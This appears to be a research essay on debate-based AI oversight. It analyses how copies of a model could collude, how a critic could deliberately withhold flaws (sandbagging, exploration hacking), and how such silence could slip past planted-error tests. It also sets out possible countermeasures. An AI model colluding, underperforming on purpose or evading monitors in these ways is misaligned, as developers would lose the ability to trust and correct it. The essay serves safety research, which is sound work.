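A model deliberately underperforms when it could do better in training but chooses not to. Two copies of a model gain nothing from this in a strictly zero-sum game, since each averages zero whether both try or both underperform. Even a model that expects its copy to make the same choice has no reason to prefer underperforming.

This changes if both copies have a goal outside the game, such as keeping a flaw in some research from being noticed. If the critic exposes the flaw, it earns ½ and the proposer loses ½. If the critic stays silent, it loses ½ and the proposer earns ½, but the flaw survives, which is worth g to each copy.

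| | Proposer | Critic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic exposes the flaw | −½ | ½ | 0 |
| Critic stays silent | ½ + g | −½ + g | 2g |

The pair benefits from silence whenever g is above zero. If g is below 1, the critic still does better for itself by speaking up. If g is above 1, silence is the critic's best choice, so the copies can keep to it without agreement or trust.

Copies probably have the same goals, but that doesn't always make them allies. A model that only wants its own side to win each debate still opposes its copy. The danger comes from goals about the wider world, which both copies can satisfy together.

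Training also discourages the critic from staying silent about a flaw. Gradient updates depend on the reward, not on g, so whenever the critic happens to expose the flaw and wins, the update makes exposure more likely. Silence can last only if the critic almost never tries exposing the flaw. Buhl and colleagues call it exploration hacking when a model avoids a strategy so that training can't reinforce it. For their central claim, that debate training can limit the share of misaligned outputs, they explicitly assume that the model does not deliberately underperform during training.

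To support that assumption, they want an "exploration guarantee", meaning evidence that the model isn't passing up substantial reward. They do not yet know how to obtain one. Their suggestions include training a second model to predict what untried strategies would earn, and comparing the debaters with the best of many responses from a model developers trust. Researchers could also study models they have deliberately made to hold back.

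Such a guarantee would not require anyone to establish a model's motives, and the same evidence would help rule out accidental stagnation. But the guarantee depends on a judge that rewards good criticism. If the judge can't recognise an error, a critic gives up no reward by staying silent about it.

The evidence on deliberate underperformance in debate is weak because the debaters that Kenton and colleagues prompted to misbehave had no goal of their own to protect.

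### Would rewarding the defector be enough?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that AIs capable enough to matter would probably collude. In *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they imagine a few children who nominally govern a city of sociopaths. Rivalry between factions of sociopaths protects the children at first, but it is unlikely to last once the factions see what they could gain by working together.

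The children could reward anyone who exposes a plot. In the table above, moving 10 points to the critic instead of 1 would make exposure worthwhile for any g below 10. Each conspirator would also have to worry that another might claim the reward first. Copies have less reason to worry about this because they are likely to make the same decision, so adding more of them may do little to raise the chance that one defects.

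Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the reward works only until misaligned AIs can seize the resources that fund it. They also expect the stakes to be highest when oversight matters most, because misaligned AIs that help people build an aligned superintelligence lose their last chance to take control. In that case, g could be far larger than any reward a developer could offer.

The answer is persuasive for systems that could take control of their own rewards, but much less so for systems that can't. Buhl and colleagues limit their argument to a slightly superhuman system with few ways to affect the outside world, doing work in which a few bad decisions can cause only a little damage. So the disagreement is partly about which systems debate is meant for. *If Anyone Builds It* also points out that separately trained models can already exchange messages that people don't notice. This is evidence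 that models could coordinate, but it doesn't show that they would want to.

The reply also has a practical weakness. Raising the reward for exposing errors also raises the reward for inventing them, unless the judge can tell real errors from invented ones. The trained critics that misled weak judges were rewarded for inventing errors.

### Choosing a different critic

Developers could change the critic or test it with errors they planted. The table compares four options. The entries on holding back are based mostly on reasoning, because the experiments cited here measured missed errors, not motives.

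| Option | Shared blind spots | Deliberate holding back | Tests of shared blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate weights, same starting model | Probably little help | Little help if both inherit the goal | Some, indirect |
| Critic from another family | Some help | Helps if the goals differ | Several |
| Older checkpoint | Uncertain | Helps if it predates the goal | Indirect only |
| Planted errors with known answers | Measures them, if the errors are realistic | Can reveal frequent silence | Several, but not as rewards in debate training |

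Separate weights stop one role's training from interfering with the other's, which may be why separate teachers and students did better in *PopuLoRA*. But two models with the same starting point begin with the same knowledge, and both would have any goal acquired before the split. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found that changing the training seed, the model family or the style of prompt did not eliminate shared errors.

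*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared reviewers from different model families on 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had apparently written, with 150 planted errors. A single review by GPT-5.4 was not significantly better than one by the original model in a fresh session. One review by each model found 56.7 per cent of the errors between them, whereas two by the original model found 42.7 per cent. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the benefit may have come from GPT-5.4's ability rather than its different origin. A cheaper model from another family did no better than the original.

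The records of the original model's reviews are incomplete, and Song could not verify them. The design may also understate how much oversight is lost by using a copy. Planted errors aren't necessarily mistakes the original model would have made, so it may have had no special difficulty seeing them.

A developer should therefore choose a critic by how many of the proposer's own errors it misses. If a copy misses 50 per cent and a weaker model from another family misses 60 per cent, the copy is the better critic, even though it shares the proposer's blind spots. The weaker model may still be worth adding as a second critic, because if it misses errors independently of the copy, the two together miss 30 per cent.

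An older checkpoint could help against deliberate silence if it dates from before the model acquired the outside goal, though developers might not know when that was. It may still share the newer model's blind spots. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) compared models' reviews of research papers. Gemini 4 models reported mathematical or technical errors in 33 to 62 per cent of reviews, and GPT models in 8 to 29 per cent. Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.8 reported none, so going back a version or two would not have produced any such reports. An older checkpoint is also usually weaker, and a proposer can learn to exploit a critic that never changes.

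When developers plant errors, they know what the critic should find. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), two models reviewed papers containing 145 planted errors and caught only a small fraction. Adding one sentence telling them to verify the content roughly doubled the number they caught. A critic with a low catch rate may therefore still be able to find more errors, and developers could test this by comparing its catch rates under different instructions or rewards.

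Planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones, so developers also need questions that have known answers and that the proposer got wrong by itself. When nobody knows the answers, contradictions can reveal some shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues asked models to judge pairs of claims of which exactly one was true, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If two models both accept both claims, they must share an error. On one set of questions, typically 37 per cent of the claims that two models both accepted were false. Across the datasets where shared errors were common, this check could prove that at least 2 to 11 per cent of jointly accepted claims were false. It can't detect an error when both models consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one.

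Planted errors are also a poor way to detect a critic that deliberately leaves a few errors unreported. If a critic held back on one error in 100, developers would need to plant about 300 errors for a 95 per cent chance of including at least one that it held back on. If the critic also missed 30 per cent of errors by accident, that one case would look like any of the 90 or so ordinary misses. And a critic that held back only on errors that served its outside goal might report every planted error, since the planted ones would not serve that goal.
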